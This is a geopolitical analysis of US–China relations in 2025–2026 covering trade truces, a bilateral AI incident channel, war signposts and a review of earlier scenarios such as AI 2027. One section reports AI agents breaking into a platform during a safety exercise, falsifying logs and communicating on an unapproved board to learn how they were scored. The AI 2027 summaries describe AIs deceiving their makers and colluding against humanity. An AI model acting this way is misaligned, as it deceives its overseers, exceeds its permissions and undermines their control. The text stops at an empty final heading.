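Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October to discuss rare earths, soybeans, fentanyl and TikTok, and Bessent announced a "very successful" framework (NDTV Profit, *US, China Reach Framework For Trump-Xi Meeting*). Trump and Xi approved the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its new controls for a year, the United States suspended its wider sanctions, and the 100% tariff never took effect. Beijing, which had stopped buying American soybeans, also agreed to buy at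 least 87.5 million tonnes of US crops over three and a half years (Gandhi 2025, *Trump may visit China in November 2026 to attend Apec Summit*).

In April 2025, new American tariffs and Chinese retaliation pushed rates above 100%, and the first truce took about 40 days to reach. By October each government knew how quickly the other could do damage, which probably explains why the fight was shorter even though the threats were just as large. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, says the Busan truce capped US tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20%.

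The truce steadied relations between the two presidents. In November 2025 Bessent spoke of up to four meetings between them in the following year, and they had held three by the end of November 2026. But the dispute over minerals continued, and in September 2026 Washington was still pressing Beijing to supply more rare-earth magnets. The episode also gave both countries more reason to decouple, since each had seen how exposed it was.

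The threat still restrains both sides. After the American rule on overseas data centres in November 2026, Beijing spoke of countermeasures, but Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to hold off on reimposing the rare-earth controls. Doing so would wreck the truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

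### Did rogue agents produce the incident channel?

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the AI incident channel of September 2026 to the nuclear hotline. If the comparison holds, the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier should have led to the channel, as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline.

The attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built on the company's models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. METR thought the agents attacked the platform mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

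Washington and Beijing had started down the road to a channel before any of this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May | Reuters relays a report that both governments are weighing official AI talks |
| Before the summit of 14–15 May | An AI hotline is already under discussion |
| 19 May | China's foreign ministry confirms that the presidents agreed on an AI dialogue |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
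| Late July | Officials are planning AI talks for September, as a result of the May summit |
| 20 September | Bessent proposes an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York |
| 21 September | Bessent says the two sides have agreed to set up an "incident line" |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the channel |

The May entries come from Inside Telecom's *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports*, The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported the plan for September. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the two delegations kept chip controls out of the September talks, which made it easier to reach an agreement.

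Chinese experts had also asked for such a channel before the break-in. On 12 May Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for ways to communicate about AI incidents and warned that one side could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The break-in probably changed the emphasis. In May, Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). In September he also listed "uncontrollable agents" among the main dangers. He discussed Hugging Face in the same interview, but *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* shows that he did so to blame OpenAI's management. He did not present the attack as his reason for listing uncontrollable agents.

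Bessent explained Beijing's greater willingness by pointing to a different incident, in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, quotes him as saying that the Chinese had not realised how powerful their own freely available models were. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, and it suits his claim that China's models lack guardrails.

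A third possible cause is the growing ability of the leading models, though a single advance can both support talks and increase suspicion. AI Safety in China reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Anthropic's Mythos model in May as a reason for the two countries to manage AI risks together. Four months later, China's minister of state security named the same model as a cyber threat.

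The rogue agents probably sped up and sharpened a plan that already existed. The September talks would probably still have happened without the July attack, although a channel devoted to accidents might have come later or not at all. The Cuban missile crisis had a similar effect on the hotline, but the evidence is much stronger there because both leaders had experienced the delays themselves.

Incidents since the agreement may help it last by showing that both countries are exposed. In October researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Tencent said some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations of other companies' models, and denied any deliberate targeting. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese laboratories are reluctant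 to reveal incidents because they fear for their reputations, so the public record may overstate the American share of the problem.

### August 2022: a crisis that closed channels

Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China fired missiles around the island and, three days after her arrival, cancelled a planned call between senior commanders, a set of defence policy talks and the maritime safety talks. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime. Biden and Xi did not agree to reopen military communications until November 2023.

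American officials wanted these channels most when tension was high, but Chinese officials have long suspected that safe channels encourage American ships and aircraft to operate closer to China. Cutting the channels was therefore both a punishment and a way to make the Americans more cautious. Washington cannot assume that China would keep an AI hotline open.

Relations recovered after an earlier crisis over Taiwan. Beijing recalled its ambassador from Washington in 1995 after the United States let Taiwan's president visit, then fired missiles into waters near the island. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups in March 1996. In January 1998 the two governments signed the agreement that created the maritime talks. Taiwan crises have at first closed channels between the two governments and, in this case, later led to a new one.

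Xi has kept raising Taiwan at his meetings with Trump. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Chinese account said Washington should handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious turbulence.

### Why similar shocks end differently

Economic pressure led to war in 1941. That summer the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon became an almost complete oil embargo. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last perhaps two years. It could not threaten the Americans with anything comparable, and it grew weaker every month, so its leaders chose to attack while they still could. In October 2025, by contrast, the United States and China could each hurt the other immediately, and neither was growing weaker by waiting. Chip controls could come to resemble the oil embargo if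 Beijing decided that the American lead in AI was about to become permanent and that it could not retaliate without using force.

Exposed spying has also had very different effects. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris, where a test ban was on the agenda. Khrushchev at first allowed that President Eisenhower might not have known about the flight. Eisenhower took responsibility and refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed.

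In November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, Jensen Huang resigned over his relationship with a woman Khaleej Times described as a suspected Chinese spy. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore predicted that the resignation would not damage the presidents' relationship. The presidents met for an hour and promised more cooperation on AI. Neither had to answer personally for the affair, whereas Eisenhower had taken personal responsibility for the U-2 flight.

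It is harder to judge how serious an accident must be to change minds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that AI mistakes would cost lives repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But a catastrophe might also look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government could show that its agents had entered the other's infrastructure by mistake. An accident is most useful as a warning when it frightens people into reconsidering but is clearly accidental, so that nobody retaliates.

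### RAND's Two Moonshots exercises

Nobody has seen a government respond to a rival that seems about to reach AGI, so RAND simulates the decision in its Day After AGI exercises. Participants play the US president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. Girven, writing for RAND, reports 52 two-hour sessions built on nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies an average of at least 13 players per session.

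*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots". Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed it had already crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the US government for direct support.

Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy rules to speed up American laboratories, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such claims were true and whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead.

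Their understanding of AGI shaped the rest of their advice. Those who thought it would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The two views also implied different amounts of time to act.

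The exercises support the idea that the same news can move a government towards a race or towards détente, depending on what its advisers believe. They are weaker evidence about what would happen next, because the scenario gives players only the American side of the decision and mistakes in a two-hour game have no real consequences for them. The players' views of China may also have shaped their beliefs about AGI, rather than the reverse.

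The closest historical case points towards a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States created a military research agency and a civilian space agency within a year and expanded its missile programmes.

### Six triggers compared

The grades below rate the evidence for each trigger's likely direction. "Moderate" means that at least two real cases between major powers point the same way. "Weak" means that the evidence comes from one case, from exercises or from events with several plausible causes. No trigger has the many similar cases needed for a strong grade.

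| Trigger | Likely direction | Conditions that matter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accident | Towards guardrails, or retaliation if it looks like an attack | Whether the cause is soon clear, and whether both countries feel exposed | Weak: the 2026 channel, which was already planned |
| Public capability leap | Towards a faster race, with some chance of talks | Whether leaders think the lead would be permanent | Weak: Sputnik, Mythos and RAND's exercises |
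| Exposed theft or sabotage | Little lasting change after theft; retaliation after serious sabotage | Whether a leader is personally involved, and whether anything breaks | Moderate for theft, from 2026, though the U-2 affair went the other way; weak for sabotage of AI |
| Sanctions shock | Brief escalation, then a truce | Whether each side can hurt the other quickly | Moderate: spring and October 2025, with 1941 as the exception |
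| Taiwan incident | Channels close for a year or more | Whether anyone dies, and whether US forces take part | Moderate: 1995–96 and 2022 |
| Change of leader | Either way, and informal understandings may lapse | Whether officials have a written agreement to carry on | Weak: 1953 and 2025 |

Stalin died in March 1953, and the two sides in the Korean War signed an armistice that July after two years of talks. But Eisenhower had replaced Truman in January, so historians still argue over which change mattered more. In 2025 a new American administration let the Geneva talks on AI lapse without a crisis prompting it.

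Today's truce also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would "never have a problem" while both were in power, The Straits Times reported.

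## Which signs separate managed rivalry from a slide toward war?

Similar crises can end in a truce or a war, and planners often don't know which until the crisis is over. Signposts help them judge earlier. Here, a slide toward war means that within about a year one government starts preparing to use force against the other or against Taiwan.

### What makes a sign worth watching

A good sign is visible to people outside government and hard to fake. Xi's intentions matter more than almost anything else, but nobody can observe them, whereas Taiwan's defence ministry publishes a daily count of Chinese military aircraft near the island. A government can easily stage a hug at an airport, but flying its citizens home is expensive and alarms its allies.

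Planners should choose each sign and write down a threshold for it before a shock occurs. Afterward, people who already expected war tend to see the latest event as proof, and those who did not tend to find an innocent explanation. Most importantly, a sign should be much more likely in a slide toward war than in managed rivalry. Harsh speeches are a poor sign because both governments make them whether relations are good or bad.

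### How far one sign should change a forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that planners put the chance of a slide toward war in the coming year at 10%, and that a certain sign appears in 60% of years with a slide and 15% of years without one. In 1,000 such years, the sign would appear in 60 of the 100 years with a slide and 135 of the 900 without one. The chance of a slide would therefore be about 31% (60 of 195) if the sign appeared and about 5% (40 of 805) if it did not.

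The ratio of 60 to 15 matters more than either number alone. A sign that appears in 90% of slides and 80% of other years raises the chance of a slide only from 10% to 11%, though planners would almost always see it before a war. A sign that appears in 20% of slides but 1% of other years raises the chance to 69%. If that sign is absent, the chance falls only to 8%.

Two related signs are much weaker evidence than two independent ones. Suppose surges in Chinese aircraft and warships near Taiwan each occur 60% of the time in a slide toward war and 15% of the time otherwise. If they were independent, seeing both would raise the chance of a slide from 10% to 64%. But armed forces usually send ships and aircraft to the same exercise. If a warship surge accompanies an aircraft surge 90% of the time in a slide and 75% of the time otherwise, seeing both raises the chance only to 35%.

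Reassuring signs can mislead in the same way. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported that in late November 2026 Beijing extended a pause on its minerals ban, and a Chinese airline then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Both may result from one decision to keep relations calm until Xi next meets Trump, so planners should not count them as separate reassurances.

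### Israel in 1973 and Ukraine in 2022

Israel's military intelligence chose a signpost in advance, but it was the wrong one. It believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. But President Sadat had stopped waiting for those weapons and planned a limited attack across the Suez Canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. Israel had also partly mobilised that spring, at great cost, for a war that did not come.

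In early October 1973 Egypt massed troops at the Suez Canal and called it an exercise. On 4 and 5 October Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria in a hurry, which an exercise did not explain. Israeli analysts found the departures puzzling but still rated war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

American and British officials had a similar excuse to discount the threat in late 2021, because a Russian build-up near Ukraine that spring had ended without an invasion. But this time they had secret information about Moscow's plans, and the visible signs looked less and less like an exercise. Units arrived in Belarus from Russia's Far East, and US officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. On 23 January 2022 Washington ordered the families of its embassy staff to leave Kyiv. Moscow announced on 15 February that some units were going home, but NATO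 saw no withdrawal, and Russia invaded nine days later.

French intelligence saw much of the same build-up but thought an invasion unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm. It estimated the harm well but was wrong to think this would deter Putin. Like the Israeli analysts, it gave more weight to a theory of how a sensible enemy would behave than to evidence of what the enemy was doing. An analyst who is sure that Beijing would never risk its trade or Taiwan's chip factories could repeat the mistake.

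The warning over Ukraine only partly succeeded. It did not prevent the invasion, and many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. The two cases also suggest that the clearest signs come late. Soviet families left about two days before the 1973 war, and American families left about a month before the 2022 invasion. A company would need much longer to move chips or find another supplier, so it has to act on weaker signs and keep its first steps cheap.

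### Ten signposts for the United States and China

| What would suggest a slide | Where to look | Reading in early December 2026 | False alarm to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side ignores an alert on the AI incident channel | Statements from both governments | No publicly known use | Silence because nothing has happened, or because nobody staffs the line yet |
| China lets a pause on mineral controls lapse, or stops granting licences | China's commerce ministry and monthly customs data | Pauses run until January 2027 | Bargaining before a trade deadline |
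| A new US chip rule leads Beijing to cancel a summit | US Commerce Department and both leaders' schedules | Rule issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead | Disputes between US departments |
| Chinese forces stay in place after a large exercise near Taiwan | Taiwan's defence ministry | Very large drills in early November, then fewer ships | The usual autumn drills |
| Chinese coast guard ships board or turn back cargo vessels | Taiwan's coast guard | Frequent patrols | Routine patrols near outlying islands |
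| Governments tell their citizens to leave Taiwan | American and Japanese travel advice | Reports on the November drills mention no such advice | Precautions in a short crisis |
| China builds up fuel, food and chip stocks faster than prices explain | Customs data and satellite images of storage tanks | Heavy chip orders, which the chip shortage explains | Buying because prices are low or a war elsewhere threatens supplies |
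| Developers fortify or move data centres at a government's request | Planning records and company filings | The UAE considered dispersing its Abu Dhabi campus, because of Iran | Cheaper power elsewhere, or a different enemy |
| A government says that its rival has crossed a red line on AI | Leaders' speeches and military doctrine | No publicly known red line that would trigger an attack | Speeches for voters at home |
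| One side suspends military talks | Both defence ministries | Talks took place twice in November | Protest over a visit to Taiwan or an arms sale |

The most alarming sign is China's military activity around Taiwan. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese security official as saying that China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region in early November and practised attacks on cities. The official said the deployment was larger than the one for Justice Mission 2025, China's last named drills against Taiwan. ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta 24 aeronaves militares chinas cerca de la isla* (2026) reported that Taiwan counted 49 Chinese military aircraft on 3 November, the most in a single day of 2026 until then.

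There are reasons not to read too much into this. The official was anonymous, and Taiwan's government benefits when others take the threat seriously. China described its aircraft carrier's part as routine. Three weeks earlier, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026) reported that the defence ministry was watching for large drills because the usual season was approaching. If such drills take place in 90% of years with a slide toward war and 60% of other years, seeing them raises a 10% chance of a slide to only about 14%. By 13 November the number of vessels had fallen to about 70, which is why the table includes whether forces stay. Still, China did not announce or name these drills. If that becomes normal, outsiders will find it harder to distinguish the next exercise from preparations for an attack, a problem Israel faced in 1973.

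Quiet periods are no easier to interpret. In February 2026, *What to Expect in PLA Activities Near Taiwan* (Sadler and Guajardo, 2026) predicted that Chinese activity would stay subdued before a summit then planned for April. The Washington Times (2026) later reported that Taiwan had detected no Chinese military flights between 28 February and 10 March. But the summit moved to May, and Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University, counted 274 flights that month, the most of any month up to October. The November drills also came shortly before a summit. Beijing does not reliably reduce military activity before a summit, so a quiet or busy week is, on its own, weak evidence of where relations are heading.

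Other events can also explain a surge in flights. Taiwan detected 30 Chinese aircraft on 27 November, the day before its local elections, and 26 of them crossed the unofficial line down the middle of the strait, according to Infobae's *Taiwán denunció que China intensifica su actividad militar en el estrecho* (2026). Days later, China's military said its patrols over the East China Sea were a response to Japan, as Global Times' *PLA conducts combat readiness patrols in East China Sea airspace* (2026) reported.

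Coast guard patrols get less attention but could matter more for chip supply, because a quarantine would start with them. Taiwan's coast guard recorded 12 incursions by Chinese government vessels in October, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, matching June's high for the year and nearly double the monthly average of about 6.6. On 31 October China's coast guard announced a "regular law-enforcement patrol" east of Taiwan. If patrols began inspecting cargo ships, that would be a far stronger sign of escalation than an increase in patrols that only sail past.

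Economic signs are better at distinguishing a truce from a trade war than peace from war. Beijing's sweeping rare-earth controls of October 2025 led to a truce within three weeks. Chip rules are an even weaker sign, because they may reflect disagreement within the US government. Trump put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen and said he did not want to "insult China just before you get there", CNA reported. Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips. Mineral licences deserve closer attention than announcements, because officials can slow them without announcing it.

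US and Chinese military talks continued through the November drills. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, while Taiwan was counting the year's highest number of aircraft. Naval officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and agreed on topics for a 2027 meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Talks alongside military pressure are typical of managed rivalry. Beijing cancelled such talks in 2022 without going to war, so a suspension should worry planners most if it coincides with warning signs that have a different cause.

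The AI incident channel may be the hardest sign to interpret, because silence means little and frequent use could be a good sign. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) draws on history for ways to reduce the risk, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow is a useful example. In June 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only investigating. An unanswered message would have been far more worrying. In November 2026 Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips had probably made AI safety talks less likely, because Beijing was unsure whom in Washington it could talk to.

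Red lines and fortified data centres are ambiguous signs, since the debate over mutual sabotage deterrence shows that either could be part of an effort to keep the peace. The danger signs would be an accusation that the rival had already crossed a red line, or a sudden move to protect sites that developers had been willing to leave exposed.

### The truce calendar

Dates set in advance make useful tests, because neither government can choose afterwards what counted. Several fall within a few weeks of each other.

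In September, Washington and Beijing extended their trade truce by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end on 27 November. Beijing extended the suspension on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida.

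| Date | Test | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2026 | Trade truce ends | Extended to 10 January |
| 27 November 2026 | Pause on China's minerals ban ends | Extended to 27 January |
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 near Miami | Trump says Xi will attend |
| 10 January 2027 | Tariff relief and the pause on new rare-earth controls end | Talks on an extension continue |
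| 27 January 2027 | Extended minerals pause ends | Undecided |

The minerals decision was a test, because Beijing could have retaliated against the chip rule by letting the pause expire. Its choice to extend the pause is mildly reassuring. But in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, pointed out that China had only extended the pause and kept the underlying controls. Exporters still need licences, and China still bans sales to American military users. The extension also lasts only two months, compared with the year Beijing granted in 2025.

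Cancelling the Miami meeting would be stronger evidence about a slide toward war than holding it. Suppose the presidents would meet in 90% of years without a slide and 60% of years with one. If the chance of a slide were 10% beforehand, a meeting would lower it to about 7% and a cancellation would raise it to 31%. Xi's absence alone could be a false alarm, since he also missed the G20 summits of 2023 and 2025. A cancellation after Trump had announced the visit would be harder to dismiss. If the meeting takes place, planners could check whether the two sides publish the action plan for "strategic stability" that they agreed to draw up in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

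The January deadlines look harder to meet. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to respond, VOA reported. The Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, take control in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, told CNA that the chance to preserve the detente was shrinking. He then expected more retaliation on both sides, with China again restricting rare earths.

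A lapse on 10 January would therefore be fairly likely even without a slide toward war, so it is a weak sign by itself. If the truce ended but officers kept meeting and China's ships went home after their exercises, relations would resemble the trade war of 2025. If China also began stopping cargo ships bound for Taiwan, or foreign governments told their citizens to leave, planners should not wait for the next deadline.

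## How well did earlier scenarios foresee US–China relations?

Signposts help only with the futures that planners thought to prepare for. Since 2021, several groups have written scenarios that cover US–China relations in the 2020s, and some of the dates in them have passed.

### How to grade a scenario

A fair test uses only claims about US–China relations that have a date or deadline, keeps close to their original wording, and compares each claim with events up to 5 December 2026.

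The test must also separate forecasts from illustrations. A forecast presents an event as likely, so it counts against the forecast if the event does not happen, whereas an illustration presents the event only as possible. Some works are a little of both. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" but calls its story one of many possible futures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat even forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" and not to plan around a single number.

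Grading a long scenario one claim at a time makes sense because it is very likely to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the chance that all five happen is only 17%.

### Four works from 2021 to 2024

In March 2021 the US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040*, which describes five scenarios for the world in 2040. In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technology, and the risk of a major war is low. In "Separate Silos", the world has split into self-reliant blocs around the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and a few regional powers. Late 2026 resembled both, with a trade truce and a widening split in chips. But it is too early to judge either scenario, and a set that includes both close trade and separate blocs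 will partly fit almost any outcome.

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the future that he tried to make as realistic as possible. The *AI 2027* website credits it with predicting sweeping export controls on AI chips, and the United States imposed the first broad ones in October 2022. The prediction was clearly correct, though the controls were not a complete surprise, since the United States had already cut Huawei off from the most advanced chip factories in 2020.

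Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 essay read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Neither he nor the website is an independent judge, and much of their praise concerns technology rather than governments.

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published four scenarios for 2032 in its 2023 book *Silicon Triangle*. More than two dozen experts listed over 200 forces that could shape the decade, according to Magistad's *Scenarios for Future US-China Competition*. A smaller team narrowed the list to two questions: whether the world economy would be open or split into blocs, and whether the United States or China would lead in technology.

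| | The United States and its partners lead in technology | China leads in technology |
|---|---|---|
| Economy split into blocs | "Cold War 2.0": constant readiness for war, but China does not take Taiwan | "Downward Spiral": China has seized Taiwan and cuts off minerals to punish other countries |
| Open economy | "Great-Power Happy Hour": China is weaker and trades under Western rules | "China Dream": Taiwan joins China voluntarily |

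These four are illustrations, but the team also thought it "all but certain" that at least the early years of the decade would move towards blocs and confrontation. This forecast was mostly right. Washington widened its chip controls and signed supply-chain declarations with its partners, but confrontation came in bursts, with truces in between. The forecast was also fairly safe, because the team worked during 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine was already pushing countries into blocs.

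In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and expected some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, a prediction that is not yet due. He also warned that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without public evidence of such a leak, but nobody can tell whether he was right, because a successful theft might stay secret.

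*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay. It found three on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. According to the scorecard, this miss weakens the essay's geopolitical argument. The reason is probably that Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to stay ahead by keeping their methods secret, whereas Chinese companies have published strong models that anyone can download.

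### The US–China story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has the most detailed US–China story of these works. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows two fictional companies: OpenBrain, an American company that leads the field, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival.

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, equal to three million H100 chips, and DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leader has long distrusted software companies but now orders a national effort. Laboratories start sharing their research, and DeepCent gets a huge data centre in a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some officials suggest blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. China's spies think they can steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, but perhaps only once, so Party leaders must decide whether to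 steal the current model or wait for a better one that may also be better protected.

In February 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an OpenBrain model that hacks almost as well as the best people. They use an insider's access to copy about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent. These do little immediate damage, because 40% of China's AI compute is now in a secure zone with no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

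By August 2027 AI systems do most AI research, and DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. The White House draws up plans for giving OpenBrain other American companies' data centres, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones. In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan, which still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. In October *The New York Times* reports that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against its makers. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The story then branches on whether a committee of company and government officials decides to slow down.

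In the race ending, the committee presses on. China is three months behind by November and offers large concessions for a treaty, but the president refuses. Over the next year each country's AI persuades its armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both AIs with one the AIs designed together, supposedly to serve both countries. The AIs made the deal for their own benefit, and in mid-2030 the new system kills almost everyone.

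In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain later shuts off the suspect AI. The president gives OpenBrain the compute of its American rivals, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. In December 2027 China again wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspector, but the two governments reach no agreement. The United States tightens export controls and requires location tracking in chips. American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow the Chinese project by about 25%, and later by 40%.

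The deal comes in July 2028, after China's AI secretly offers to betray Beijing. The American AI tells the White House about the offer. The published treaty requires both countries to replace their chips with ones that run only a jointly designed AI, which enforces the terms. Around 2030 the AIs help protesters bring down the Chinese government.

In neither ending do leaders reach an agreement without AI negotiators, and in both Washington first turns down a chance to bargain.

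### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

The theft, the talk of strikes and both endings in AI 2027 are not yet due. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, so its picture of China in mid-2026 is a reasonable place to start.

*AI 2027* put Chinese models six months behind American ones, close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, and gave China 12% of compute, close to Epoch AI's figure of about 10%. But the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's compute at the end of 2026 is little more than half of *AI 2027*'s figure for mid-2026.

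The prediction of a national effort has been wrong so far, because there was still no public evidence of one in early December. Beijing did intervene in its companies' use of compute, but its rationing of Nvidia chips left the laboratories with less compute.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's own numerical forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes and finds that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5% on a standard coding test, against a forecast of 85%. The paper judges most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. The grading is careful but covers only 2025 and does not assess the scenario's story about China.

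If governments react to what AI can do and not to the calendar, AI progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* should delay their decisions too. The scenario placed the Chinese national effort in mid-2026, about 14 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 14 months become about 22, which moves the effort to early 2027 and the theft of Agent-2 from February 2027 to early 2028. This is a good reason to keep watching for both. But a forecast whose dates can always be moved is hard to prove wrong, so the fairest verdict is that *AI 2027* missed its published date for the national effort.

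The narrow gap between American companies could matter more for relations with China. The forecasters had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but put the real gap at zero to two months. With several companies almost level, one company's decision to slow down would not slow the United States, and spies would have several laboratories to target. Washington would need the companies to agree among themselves before it could offer Beijing a pause.

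### An invasion in late 2026, and four futures from OpenAI

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a forum post from April 2025, accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions but changes the politics. In its scenario, a trade war leads to a depression, and by early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan. China invades in late 2026, and the United States stays out. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory so that China cannot have it. New factories would take more than four years to build, so AI progress slows almost to a halt by the end of 2027.

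None of this had happened by 5 December 2026. The author wrote that this was not the most likely path and offered it only to show that *AI 2027*'s outcome was not inevitable, so it would be unfair to count the invasion as a failed forecast.

*AI Global Scenario-Planning* is an undated repost of an analysis by OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations team, with added comments from a Chinese strategic viewpoint. The team describes four futures for "the next two years", which depend on how much compute each country has and how widely people adopt its AI. In "America's AI Century", the United States solves its shortage of power and data centres and opens a large lead. In "The US Standard", American construction slows, but other countries still prefer American models. In "China's AI+ World", China wins customers with cheap, adaptable models while the United States keeps adding compute. In "Global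 AI with Chinese Characteristics", looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown put China ahead.

These four scenarios are also illustrations, and they give no start date, so it is unclear when their two years end. The commentator, not OpenAI, gives "China's AI+ World" the highest probability, 40%. All four describe who sells the most AI, and none describes a truce, a treaty or a war.

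### Hits, misses and claims nobody can judge

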